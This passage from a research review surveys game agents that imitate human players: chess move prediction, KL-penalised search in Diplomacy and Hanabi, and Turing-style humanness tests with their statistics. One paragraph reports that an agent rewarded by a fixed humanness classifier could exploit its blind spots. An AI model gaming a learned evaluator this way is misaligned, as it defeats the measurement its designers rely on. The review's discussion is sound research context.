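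What an agent has learned about a player can also go out of date as the player adapts to the agent. Suppose the two meet head-on in the ring. The agent infers that the player walks clockwise and turns round to go the same way. Meanwhile, the player has concluded that the agent walks anticlockwise and turns round too, so they meet again on the other side. A shorter memory would help the agent notice the player's turn but would also make it react to chance movements. Ni and colleagues tried memories of 1 to 400 timesteps and found that longer ones generally worked better. But each of their simulated partners kept to a single policy, so old observations never became misleading the way they can with a person who is learning.

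## How can an agent improve at a game and still play like a person?

An agent trained to imitate people plays much as they do but rarely becomes better than them. Training for reward can make an agent much better, but *Pixels to Play* (2025) notes that its play then often differs markedly from the human style. To get both skill and a human style, researchers usually first train an agent to imitate people, then improve it while penalising departures from human play.

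### Predicting the next human move in chess

Lichess, a free chess website, hosts over a million games a day and gives every player a rating. A player rated 200 points above the opponent wins about 75% of the time. The game records let researchers ask which move a person with a given rating will make in a given position.

Weakening a strong chess engine makes it lose more games, but it still makes different mistakes from a person who loses as often. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) limited how far ahead the engine Stockfish could look. The weakened versions chose the same move as the human player in 33% to 41% of positions, and the strongest of them usually matched even weak players' moves best. Leela, an engine trained by self-play, matched at most 46% of moves.

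The researchers then trained a Leela-style network on human games and called it Maia. They made nine versions, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, and trained each on 12 million games. Their accuracy ranged from 46% to 53%, and each version did best on players rated close to those it had learned from.

The nine versions weren't very consistent with each other. One version might predict that players would find a good move, the next that slightly better players would miss it, and a third that players would find it again. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. The probability it assigned to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of sampled positions, compared with 1% for the original versions.

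*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a system that treats a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model treats text. Allie also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. Maia-3, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), is now the most accurate. The table compares the systems on 884,049 positions from fast games played on Lichess in 2022.

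| Model | Parameters | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Maia, version closest to the player's rating | 92 million | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| Allie, network alone | 355 million | 55.7% |
| Allie, with search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |

Part of the improvement probably comes from giving the model the history of a position. Maia-2 receives only the current position, while Allie and Maia-3 also receive earlier ones. Monroe and colleagues found that adding the previous seven positions helped substantially, and that adding the previous 31 brought no significant further gain.

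If 60% of players with the same rating choose one move in a position and 40% choose another, a model that knows this exactly will still be right only 60% of the time. Maia-3's score of 57.1% therefore doesn't mean that it is 57% human. Nobody knows the highest possible score across all positions. The test also leaves out opening moves, which a model could memorise, and moves made when players are almost out of time, so it provides little information about how people play under severe time pressure.

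### Why the average player resembles nobody

A model trained on many people predicts what the group tends to do, and an agent that follows those predictions can play unlike any member of the group. For example, if beginners have a 60% chance of finding the good move in any given position and otherwise make a variety of mistakes, the good move is always the most common choice. An agent that always plays the most common move would get ten out of ten positions right, while a beginner would have about a 0.6% chance (0.6¹⁰) of doing so.

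Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this explanation in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* for why the weakest Maia versions seem to outplay the people they imitate when set to favour likely moves. The strongest version, however, plays worse than the people rated 1900 to 1999 whose moves it learned from, except in the very fastest games. Those players plan several moves ahead, while the network chooses moves without search.

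Choosing moves at random, in proportion to their predicted probabilities, brings the mistakes back but mixes different players' styles. If half the players are always cautious and half always aggressive, a clone without memory is equally likely to make each decision in either style. Over six decisions, it keeps to one style only 1 time in 32, whereas every real player always does. Remembering earlier choices helps, as it did with the commuters and their two routes.

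A model can also learn from one person's games. *Matilda* (2026) reports that adapting Maia to an individual raised accuracy by four to five percentage points but required at least 5,000 of that person's games. A newer method, Maia4All, needs about 20 because it starts from the profiles of prototype players.

Averaging does more damage when the output is a number, such as a steering angle. If half of all drivers pass a tree on the left and half pass it on the right, the average angle leads straight into the tree. Allie's predictions of thinking time have a milder form of this problem, because training penalises squared error, and predicting the mean minimises the expected squared error. If half the players reply after 1 second and half after 19, the best guess is 10 seconds, which nobody takes. People who played Allie complained that it sometimes took a long time to move when only one move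 was reasonable, and averaging may be part of the reason.

### Imitation in 3D games

Chess notation records every move, but a video of someone playing Minecraft doesn't show which keys they pressed. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) used a small set of recordings that included key presses and mouse movements to train a network to work out the player's actions from the video. The network then labelled a huge collection of online videos. Behaviour cloning on these labelled videos produced an agent that played with a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions a second. *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning* (2021) had already applied cloning to a shooter, with competent results according to *Cortex* (2026), a paper on cloning for the shooter Quake.

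Each of those agents learned a single game. *NitroGen* (2026) extends cloning to hundreds of games by using videos in which players display their controller on screen. A trained model locates the controller and identifies the button presses, which yielded 40,000 hours of labeled play. People who publish such videos are probably keener and more skilled than most players, so the agent may learn a skewed version of normal play. It also receives only one frame at a time, so it can't infer which style the player had been following. P2P, another recent model, uses a history of 200 frames and has a public dataset of more than 8,300 hours of play with recorded inputs.

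Other recent systems combine imitation with language. *GTAGym* (2026) lists Lumine, which learns to control open-world games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse, and SIMA 2, which adds higher-level reasoning and self-improvement to an agent that follows instructions in 3D worlds. These systems are mainly meant to complete tasks, which an agent can do without moving like a person.

### How small mistakes compound

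A cloned agent that turns slightly too far in Minecraft may get stuck against a cave wall. Good players seldom get stuck there, so few recordings show how to get out. The clone's next action is therefore likely to be wrong too, a problem researchers call compounding error.

Let ε be the probability of a mistake in a familiar situation and T the number of actions. If the agent recovers from each mistake at once, it takes εT wrong actions on average. In the worst case, it never recovers and every action from the first mistake onwards is wrong. The expected number of wrong actions is then

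Σₜ [1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ], for t = 1 to T

which is roughly εT²/2 as long as εT is small. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the agent that recovers takes one wrong action and the other takes about 368. At 20 actions a second, 1,000 actions last only 50 seconds. A chess game gives each player a few dozen moves, which leaves less time for errors to accumulate.

In DAgger, an older method that *Cortex* credits with formalising the problem, the clone plays, people show what they would have done in the situations it reached, and the clone trains again with these corrections added to its data. P2P also trains on human corrections of this kind, but they make up less than 1% of its annotated data.

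Reinforcement learning also helps, because the agent practises in the situations its own play creates. Baker and colleagues used it to fine-tune an agent that had learned Minecraft by imitating people, and the agent then solved tasks that one trained from scratch with reinforcement learning could not. But the reward does not favour human habits, so the agent can drift further from them the more it practises.

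### The penalty for leaving human play

To limit the drift, researchers subtract a penalty from the reward. Let h(a) be the human model's probability for action a, Q(a) the action's expected return, and π(a) the agent's probability. The agent maximises

J(π) = Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ KL(π ‖ h)

The first term is the expected return. The second is the KL divergence of the agent's policy from the human one, and λ sets how much that divergence costs. The best policy is

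π*(a) = h(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of h(b) · exp(Q(b)/λ) over all actions b, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for Q(a) and put the result into J:

J(π) = λ ln Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*)

The agent's policy has no effect on the first term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only if the two policies are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*.

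The formula multiplies the probability that people choose each action by a factor that grows with the action's value. The table shows the calculation for three actions with values 0, 0.5 and 1, which people choose with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05.

| λ | First action | Second action | Third action | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human policy (λ infinitely large) | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
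| 1 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | under 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

At λ = 0.5, the agent earns more than twice as much reward as the human policy and still makes choices that a person might well make. At λ = 0.1, it nearly always takes the action that people choose 5% of the time.

If people instead choose the third action only once in a million times and the first 75% of the time, then at λ = 0.1 the agent takes the second action about 98% of the time and the third less than 0.1%. The penalty thus lets the agent prefer the best of the actions people take while keeping it away from those they almost never take. If the human model gives an action a probability of exactly zero, the agent never takes it, even if it would win the game.

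λ is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards, so if all rewards double, λ must double to give the same policy. If h gives every action the same probability, the formula reduces to Boltzmann rationality (with β = 1/λ), which models people as noisy but reward-seeking.

### Search that makes chess programs more human

Strong chess and Go programs often use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations and spends more time on those that look promising. A policy network tells it which moves to try first. Jacob and colleagues used a network trained on human games for this and relied on an earlier proof that such a search approximately maximises value minus a KL penalty. (The divergence runs in the opposite direction, from h to π, so the formula above does not hold exactly.)

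McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that search made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points worse. Using other settings, Jacob and colleagues later found that search improved accuracy, from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated 1900 and from 57.8% to 58.5% for professional Go players. The programs with search also won more than 85% of games against the same networks without it. Strength and resemblance improved together because the networks had been weaker than the people they imitated. When the pull towards the human network was too weak, search reduced accuracy, from 51.1% to 47.4% for players rated 1100.

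Those tests used recorded games. In live play, 2,412 people played 7,483 fast games on Lichess against Maia or one of several versions of Allie. The main version of Allie searches in proportion to the time a person would probably spend on the move. The researchers wanted Allie to be an even match for players at every level, so they grouped opponents by rating and measured how far Allie's level of play was from theirs.

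| Version | Average gap in rating | Level of play against opponents rated 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Maia | 146 | 2138 |
| Allie, network alone | 127 | 2136 |
| Allie, same search for every move | 80 | 2318 |
| Allie, search in proportion to thinking time | 49 | 2528 |

Search raised Allie's level against experts by almost 400 Elo points, but its overall move-matching accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. A few bad moves can lose a game without affecting accuracy much, so two programs with nearly the same accuracy can be very different opponents. Many players said Allie felt human, but they all knew they were playing a bot, and Zhang and colleagues say a proper test would have to hide this. *Matilda* continues this work with a search guided by Maia-3 that models how strong players and particular individuals differ from the average.

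### Keeping to human conventions in Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, an agent that plays unlike people also loses allies. Everyone moves at the same time, so an action's value depends on what the other players are likely to do. Jacob and colleagues therefore let all players' policies adjust to one another over many rounds of simulated choices before each turn. In round t, each player's policy is

πₜ(a) ∝ exp( [Qₜ₋₁(a) + λ ln h(a)] / (κₜ₋₁ + λ) )

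where Qₜ₋₁(a) is the action's average value against the choices sampled so far. The number κ shrinks towards zero, which leaves h(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), as before. They named the method piKL. At λ = 0.1, it predicted people's orders as well as the human clone did and scored 1.4 times as much. At λ = 0.001, it did better than search without a penalty on both measures.

If λ is too small, the penalty can fail to stop agents from developing their own convention in self-play. Suppose that in the narrow corridor, passing is worth 1, bumping is worth 0, and people keep right 80% of the time. When two agents adjust to each other with λ = 0.5, they can settle only on keeping right, which they do about 96% of the time. With λ = 0.1, they can also settle on keeping left. If the partner nearly always keeps left, going left is worth almost 1 more than going right. At this λ, that multiplies the odds of going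 left by about e¹⁰, or 22,000, which far outweighs people's 4-to-1 preference for the right.

Diplodocus, the agent in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, gets around this by using different values of λ for itself and for others. While planning, it assumes that each player's λ could be anything from 0.0001 to 0.1, so some players stay close to human habits. For its own move it uses 0.0001, except on the first turn, so it chooses something close to the best response to players who act more or less like people. Its self-play training uses the same penalised planning throughout in place of ordinary equilibrium search, and keeps the human model fixed.

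Sixty-two people, from beginners to experts, played 200 games without communication. Each game had six people and one agent. The people knew that an agent was present but not which player it was, and they were paid by the hour to discourage collusion. Two versions of Diplodocus, trained with different values of λ, played 50 games each, as did DORA, the agent trained without human data, and BRBot, a best response to a human clone. With seven players, an even share of the points would be 14.3%.

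| Agent | Average score | Standard error | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 3% | 32 |

DORA's result in these seven-player games with people confirms what the games between agents had suggested. The four-point difference between Diplodocus and BRBot is less certain, because its standard error is nearly six points. The paper acknowledges this, and that the results do not prove Diplodocus is better than the best people. The contractor who ran the games also ended many of the first 80 too early.

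Three expert players examined the games without knowing which agent was which. Each picked one of the two Diplodocus versions as the strongest agent and one as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. In games among agents, with standard errors of only about one point, the two versions scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%. An agent that started from human-trained networks but had no penalty scored 15%, and it became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. So starting from human data is not enough, because an agent trained without a penalty gradually loses what it learned from them.

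### Cicero and the full game

In the full game of Diplomacy, players send each other private messages, which an agent trained by self-play alone would be unlikely to write in English. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, an agent that combines a language model with a planner. The planner uses the board and the conversations to predict what every player will do, weighing how good each action is and how often people choose it. It uses networks trained by self-play with a penalty for straying from human behaviour.

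The planner directs the language model through "intents", which are sets of actions for Cicero and the player it is writing to. For itself, Cicero uses the action it currently plans to take. For the other player, it picks the action that is best for Cicero among those that seem likely. The language model then writes a message that fits the intent, such as a request to support an attack on Bulgaria. Filters remove messages that are nonsensical, contradict the intent or would be strategically harmful. Cicero plans again whenever it sends or receives a message.

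To train the language model, the researchers needed human messages labelled with intents, but players don't write down their intents. The final orders are a poor substitute, since a player may have lied or changed their mind. So a separate model, trained on conversations that seemed truthful, inferred for each message what both players would have done if the conversation had stopped there. The full dataset contained 125,261 online games, 40,408 of them with conversations, and almost 13 million messages.

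Experts rated unfiltered messages in 126 situations and found 93% of Cicero's consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a model that received the game state but no intents and 76% for one that received neither. The design also favours honesty, because Cicero bases its messages on what it plans to do, but whether it was honest in practice is disputed.

Cicero played 40 games in an online league from August to October 2022 and sent 5,277 messages. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. SciTechDaily's *artificial intelligence agent is a winner at the game of diplomacy* reports that it played 82 different people and that the researchers saw no messages suggesting that anyone took it for an AI, though some players may have had suspicions they didn't mention. These results are for the whole system, so they don't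 show how much the penalty contributed. Tournament games without messages give better evidence of the penalty's effect, because agents with and without it played against the same group of people.

### Hanabi

In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested the same approach in Hanabi, where all players share the reward. They used the penalty three times. First, they improved a human clone with penalised search to get a human model covering a wider range of skill. Next, they trained a best response to this model, with a penalty to keep the response human-like. Finally, they added penalised search during play to help the agent in situations that its training had not covered.

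Two large experiments tested the agent with people. In the first, the agent did better than human experts when each was paired with a varied group of players they had not practised with. In the second, experts played repeatedly with the agent and with an ordinary best response to a clone, and scored higher with the agent. The second experiment is more useful here because both agents used human data, so the advantage must come from how the researchers used it. But it tests all three steps together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered.

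*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) also used a large collection of human Hanabi games, in this case to build simulated players that other groups can test their agents with instead of recruiting people. The paper notes that these simulated players still need to be validated in games with people.

### Building actions from human recordings

A penalty on single actions can miss how people move over a second or two. In a 3D game, an agent that flicks the view left and right may press keys that people often press, but in an order and at a speed that no person would. Some designers therefore add penalties for unnatural movement to the reward, as in one agent trained to navigate a 3D game.

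*Learning Human-Like RL Agents Through Trajectory Optimization With Action Quantization* (2025) uses a method called Macro Action Quantization, which instead restricts what the agent can do. A neural network compresses short sequences of actions from human recordings into a limited set of codes. The sequence each code stands for depends on the situation, so the same code might mean a smooth left turn in a corridor and something else at a door. The agent then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning, except that it chooses a code and carries out the whole sequence.

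This gives the agent far fewer sequences to choose from. With six buttons, there are 6⁵ = 7,776 possible sequences of five actions, but a set of 16 codes leaves only 16. The method has no λ to tune and works with any reinforcement learning algorithm. *Enhancing Human-Likeness in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Hierarchical Macro Action Quantization* (2026) extends it by arranging the sequences in a hierarchy.

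The restriction applies within each sequence, not to the order in which the agent combines them. An agent rewarded for collecting coins could walk, turn and jump as people do but still circle the same corner for an hour because the coins reappear there. Penalizing long stretches of play that differ from human play would discourage this, but it would require a model of human play that can evaluate a whole plan, and most of the models in this section predict only the next move.

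## How is human-likeness measured, and why is that difficult?

A model that predicts the next human move can show how often an agent chooses as people do, but not whether a whole match looks human. Researchers can ask people to judge that, using versions of a test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In his test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a program and then says which is which. Turing was interested in intelligence, but the versions for games test only whether an agent looks human.

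### BotPrize

Hingston (2009), in *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots*, proposed a test of whether judges can tell bots from human players, and reported the first BotPrize, a 2008 contest for bots. The game was Unreal Tournament 2004, a shooter in which players score by killing one another's characters. Hingston (2010), in *A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots*, summarises the rules. A judge, a second person and a bot fought for ten minutes. All characters looked the same and had random names. The judge then rated both opponents on a five-point scale, on which only a 5 meant "human". To pass, a player needed a 5 from four of the five judges.

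No bot passed in 2008, and every person was rated higher than every bot. But two of the five people also failed, which isn't surprising with so few judges. If each judge independently has an 80% chance of recognising a person as human, that person gets at least four of the five votes needed to pass with probability 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 74%, and so fails about 26% of the time. A bot with a 50% chance of fooling each judge passes about 19% of the time.

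Judges and players said that some bots gave themselves away by shooting too accurately, while others got stuck, stood still too much or seemed to forget about an opponent. Human players were more aggressive and reacted to what was going on. In 2009 the organizers also included altered weapons without telling competitors what the changes would be. One weapon froze its target to the floor for 30 seconds, and people quickly learned to take advantage of this.

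In Hingston's 2010 design, players judged whether their opponents were human as part of the game. Players carried a gun with two firing modes, one for bots and one for people. The right mode killed the target and earned 10 points, compared with 1 point for an ordinary kill. The wrong mode killed the shooter and cost 10 points. The gun worked only once on each opponent, so players couldn't identify an opponent by trying both modes.

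This made the contest easier to run but changed the game. With ten points at stake, players had a reason to study their opponents instead of fighting them. *Assessing the Believability of Computer Players in Video Games* (2021) describes this as a source of bias. Judges also learned immediately whether they were right, so they could change their strategy during the contest. Later rules therefore removed the penalty and let judges change their minds, with only the last tag on each player counting.

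Two bots shared the prize in 2012, each with a humanness rating of 52%. According to UT Austin's *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* (2012), the goal had been 50%, and human players averaged only 40%. Since the rating is the share of "human" tags, the judges were right about people 40% of the time and about the winning bots 48% of the time, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

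The bots' success in 2012 is strange because if they had played exactly as the people did, they should also have scored about 40%. Instead, they showed more of what the judges took for human behaviour than the people did. The 50% goal means little without the human rating, because the average person would have missed it.

The two bots reached the same rating in different ways. UT^2, from the University of Texas at Austin, used neural networks that its programmers evolved for success in combat while handicapping its aim during rapid movement and at long distances. It also chased a particular enemy when this was not in its interest, because people hold grudges. The other winner, MirrorBot, copied the people around it. Its programmer, Mihai Polceanu, explains in TechRaptor's *Unreal Turing Test* that it watched for players who shot around it or used a harmless weapon, then mimicked them in real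 time, "borrowing" their humanness. His paper *MirrorBot* reports a rating of 52.2% for the bot. Players who stop fighting to see how an opponent reacts are probably more common when a judge is in the match, so some of MirrorBot's success may have depended on the test itself.

### The Navigation Turing Test

A shoot-out involves aiming, dodging, planning and exploring, so it is hard to know which of these a judge is reacting to. *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021) reduced the task to reaching a goal on a large 3D map. The goal appeared in one of 16 places, and players could only walk or run to it.

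The study compared people with two agents trained by reinforcement learning. The symbolic agent received its own position, the direction and distance of the goal, and one number for the average depth of the scene. The hybrid agent also received a coarse depth image of the view ahead. Both earned reward for approaching and reaching the goal, with a small penalty at every step and a larger one for falling off the map. Neither was rewarded for moving like a person.

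Sixty employees, recruited through internal mailing lists, each judged ten pairs of videos. For each pair, they said which video was more likely to show a human, why, and how certain they were. Half the judges saw six pairs comparing a human with the hybrid agent, and the other half saw six pairs comparing a human with the symbolic agent. In the remaining four pairs, both groups compared the two agents with each other.

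Devlin and colleagues also had to remove accidental clues. People stopped each recording by hand, so their characters stood still briefly before it ended. The researchers cut the last one to three seconds of the human videos because judges might otherwise have learned to look for the pause.

| | Group that compared people with the hybrid agent | Group that compared people with the symbolic agent |
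|---|---|---|
| Picked out the human player | 84% | 77% |
| Average uncertainty (1 = extremely certain, 5 = extremely uncertain) | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| Chose the hybrid agent over the symbolic agent | 78% | 62% |

Judges could tell people from both agents well above chance. When comparing the agents directly, both groups of judges found the hybrid agent more human-like, as the researchers had predicted. Yet judges picked out the human more often when the alternative was the hybrid agent (p = .046). If human-likeness were a single scale, the more human-like agent should also be harder to tell from a person. The difference is only just significant and the two groups saw different videos, so it may be due to chance.

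The drop from 78% to 62% is harder to dismiss (p = .013). Devlin and colleagues had matched the characteristics of the agent videos across the groups, and they suggest that the judgements depend on context. Familiarity is one possible explanation. The hybrid agent appeared in all ten pairs for the first group but only four for the second, and the reverse was true of the symbolic agent. Each group judged the agent it saw more often more favourably than the other group did. The study did not test this explanation, but if it is right, an agent's human-likeness score also depends on what else the judges saw. Scores from two papers would then not be comparable even if both used the same game and question.

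### An automatic judge

Recruiting 60 people every time a researcher changes an agent would be slow and expensive. Devlin and colleagues therefore trained neural networks to estimate the probability p that a recording shows a human. The training loss for one recording is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where y is 1 if a person played and 0 if an agent did. The label is the player's true identity, not anybody's opinion, because the researchers assumed that human judgements would be too costly to collect for training. They call these proxy labels. The training data were 100 recordings of four people and 198 of agents. For the test, they used three other people and agents from a different point in training.

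Some networks received the character's position and others received video frames, in both cases either one moment at a time or in sequence. Another received a top-down drawing of the whole path. The last received a "bar-code", made by averaging each frame into a single line of colour and placing the lines side by side.

In the test, each network had to pick the more human-like video in each pair that the judges had seen. The table shows the average over five trained copies of each network.

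| Input | Identified the person correctly | Agreed with most judges on pairs of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, one at a time | 0.850 | 0.475 |
| Positions, in sequence | 0.850 | 0.400 |
| Video frames, one at a time | 0.633 | 0.225 |
| Video frames, in sequence | 0.767 | 0.425 |
| Path from above | 0.583 | 0.525 |
| Bar-code | 0.717 | 0.475 |

The first column of scores is identity accuracy, which is also the rate of agreement with the human judges because most judges were right about every pair that contained a person. The two networks that received only positions did best, although people judge by what they see on the screen. Devlin and colleagues think the networks with video input overfitted, learning details of the training videos that did not carry over to new ones. The result shows that an automatic judge can give the same answers as people without using the same evidence.

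The second column of scores shows that none of the networks could rank the two agents as people did. The test was small, with only eight pairs, and guessing would usually get two to six right. Still, a good substitute for human judges should have got most of them right. The proxy labels may explain the failure. Both agents had the label 0 throughout training, so the loss did not reward a network for learning which of them was closer to a person. But a designer trying to make an agent more human-like needs this kind of comparison between successive versions.

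Devlin and colleagues advise against using such a network, instead of human judges, to reward an agent for looking human, because the agent can learn to exploit a fixed classifier. For example, the networks that receive only positions have no information about the camera's direction, so an agent could swing its view around wildly without lowering its score, although a person watching would notice at once.

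Live judges are harder to exploit because they can change their minds. Hingston sketched a bot that would count how often other players shot it with each mode of the judging gun. After five verdicts, it would alter its rules at random and mix them with those of the bot that people most often took for human. This was only a proof of concept, and it would learn much more slowly than an agent that can query a classifier thousands of times a second.

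A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, could replace the purpose-built classifier and explain its judgments. Those judgments would need the same check against human judges, especially on pairs of agents. The explanations would need a separate check, because a fluent account of why a movement looks mechanical isn't evidence that people see it that way.

### The agent that passed

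Two years later, several of the same researchers returned to the task in *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023). They watched the two earlier agents and noted three habits that might have shown that the agents weren't human: sudden camera swings, frequent collisions with walls and unexpectedly slow movement. They then trained a new agent that differed from the hybrid one only in its reward and actions.

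| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Sudden camera swings | A penalty for any change of camera angle above a threshold of 0.15 |
| Collisions with walls | A penalty of 0.05 for each collision |
| Slow movement | A penalty of 0.01 for any step that covers less than 220 map units |
| Abrupt turns | Six possible turning angles on each side, from 18 to 90 degrees, instead of three |

For comparison, reaching the goal earned a reward of 1. Adding such terms to a reward is called reward shaping. It requires a designer who can say what looks wrong, but no recordings of people. All three agents ended up reaching the goal in about 12 seconds, so differences in skill could not explain the different verdicts.

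Milani and colleagues recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 50 for each of the two old agents and 92 for the new one. Each judge compared a person with an agent in six pairs of videos. The median judge was right about five of the six pairs for both old agents and three of the six for the new one. The researchers concluded that the new agent was the first to pass the Navigation Turing Test.

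They also analysed 395 of the judges' explanations. Judges mentioned smoothness of movement most often, followed by signs that the player was paying attention to the surroundings or heading for a goal. Judges who were usually right tended to describe smooth movement as human. Less accurate judges more often took it as a sign of a machine, apparently because they expected an AI to move perfectly. People's beliefs about what AI can do change over time, so an agent that passes the test one year might fail it a few years later with the same videos.

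Judges were as confident about the new agent as about the symbolic one, even though they were usually right about the symbolic agent and no better than chance about the new one. Experience with games made no significant difference to accuracy. Milani and colleagues suggest that this is because everybody knows what walking looks like, and that experience would matter more in a full game.

A more awkward problem was that judges understood the question in different ways. The 2021 study had asked which video was more likely to show a human. The 2023 study asked which character moved more like a human would "in the real world", because the researchers wanted convincing characters, not ones that would deceive players about who controls them. One judge took this literally and objected that a real person would get hurt jumping from such a height. Another thought a bump into a wall showed that the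 person at the keyboard had looked away. Of 53 sampled explanations, 11 were clearly about how people play games, two were clearly about how people move in reality, and 40 could have meant either.

Judges can reach opposite verdicts depending on which reading they use. Some thought that strafing, a sideways combat move, looked human because gamers do it, even though people don't walk that way in real life. *Automatable Evaluation Method* (2010) had drawn a similar distinction before this study, separating agents that play a role well from agents that nobody can tell from a human player, and noting that people call both believable.

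### What does it mean to pass?

Milani and colleagues set a definite criterion for passing, which the 2021 study had lacked. They drew 10,000 random samples from the original judges, allowing repeats, and recorded the median accuracy of each sample. An agent passes if the range containing the middle 95% of these medians includes 0.50, the accuracy of guessing.

This criterion treats a lack of evidence as a success. Suppose judges are right in 30 of 50 comparisons. Guessing would produce a result at least that far from half about 20% of the time (p = 0.2), so an ordinary test finds no significant difference and the agent passes. If judges are right in 300 of 500, the share is the same, but guessing would produce such a result only about once in 100,000 times, so the agent fails. An agent that judges can tell from a human is therefore more likely to pass if the study uses fewer judges.

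An agent could also pass on the judges' median accuracy but clearly fail on their overall share of right answers. The range reported for the new agent's median, 0.50 to 0.50, looks more precise than it is. A judge who sees six pairs can score only 0, 1/6, 2/6 and so on, so the median often stays the same when the underlying accuracy changes. If every judge had a 57% chance of being right about each pair, slightly more than half of them would be expected to get three or fewer pairs right, and the median would still most likely be 0.50. But 57% of the study's 552 judgements is 315 right answers. If the judgements were independent, guessing would give a result that far from half only about once in a thousand times.

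Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher first decides how large a difference would matter, for example ten percentage points. The starting assumption is then that judges' accuracy is at least that far from 50%, and the data have to refute it. With p̂ as the share of right answers, n as the number of judgements and δ as the margin, the agent passes at the usual 5% level if

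p̂ − 1.645 · SE > 0.5 − δ and p̂ + 1.645 · SE < 0.5 + δ

where SE = √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n) is the standard error. In other words, the whole 90% confidence interval has to lie within the margin. The table compares the two approaches for δ = 0.1.

| Right answers | Ordinary test against guessing | 90% interval | Equivalent to guessing, within ten points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 of 50 | p = 1 | 38.4–61.6% | Not shown |
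| 30 of 50 | p = 0.2 | 48.6–71.4% | Not shown |
| 250 of 500 | p = 1 | 46.3–53.7% | Yes |
| 280 of 500 | p = 0.008 | 52.3–59.7% | Yes |
| 300 of 500 | p ≈ 0.00001 | 56.4–63.6% | Not shown |

With 50 judgements, the agent can't pass even if exactly half of the answers are right. Passing takes at least 68 judgements, and more in practice because the share of right answers is seldom exactly half. With 280 right answers out of 500, judges can tell the agent from a human player, but the difference is smaller than the researcher had decided would matter. The choice of a ten-point margin is subjective, so the researcher has to make it before seeing the results.

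Milani and colleagues repeatedly drew 50 of the 92 judges to check that the larger group had not affected their result. The 95% range for the median then ran from 0.44 to 0.63 on average. The formula is for a 90% range for a share, so it doesn't strictly apply here. But a range that extends to 0.63 hardly supports the claim that judges could not tell the difference.

The formula also assumes that every judgement is independent, but all 92 judges saw the same six pairs of videos. If the person in one video played clumsily, every judge would see that clumsy play. Adding judges would only make the verdict on those six pairs more precise. To draw conclusions about the agent, researchers need more videos, with more people playing.

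Equivalence testing also doesn't protect against careless judges. If attentive judges are right 60% of the time but two thirds of the group click at random, the overall share falls to about 53%, and with 500 judgements the agent passes the test. Researchers can check for this by giving similar judges an agent that people are known to recognise as artificial. The 2023 study is strong on this point because judges from the same platform were usually right about the two old agents, so the method could detect an unconvincing agent. The new agent's penalties evidently made a large difference, though the study doesn't establish that people can't tell the new agent from a human.

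### Measuring the play itself

Other measures compare an agent's play with human recordings and need no judges. Action prediction, the usual measure in chess, works best when many people have faced the same position. In the master's thesis *Human-like AI in Strategy Games* (Delft University of Technology), van Ham (2025) points out that this is rare in complex games and that matching single actions can mislead. Two players with the same strategy of reaching a gold mine may take different paths to it. Two others may both move a soldier forward, one to attack and the other to guard the mine. Prediction also tests the agent only in situations that people reached, so it can't reveal compounding errors.

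A second approach summarises a whole game in a few numbers and compares the agent's numbers with people's. *Automatable Evaluation Method* proposes storing these summaries of human play so that researchers can later evaluate any number of agents without recruiting more people. Its test found differences between people and even quite believable agents, but the results were hard to interpret. The lunar-lander and herding studies compared play in similar ways. The thesis lists seven earlier papers of this kind and finds no agreement on what to measure or how to compare it.

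van Ham built a turn-based strategy game in which two players try to destroy each other's tower, and described each player's style by three numbers. Aggressiveness combines forward movement with how often the player attacks. Management combines retreats, idle turns and defending units, and exploration combines sideways movement, the number of tiles visited and units sent to the gold mines. The three numbers are scaled to add up to 1.

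To compare an agent with people, van Ham used the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √( (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) )

where x is the agent's average style, μ is the average human style, and Σ describes how much the numbers vary and how they vary together. With a single number, d is simply the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation. If people's aggressiveness averages 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, an agent that averages 0.7 is at a distance of 3.

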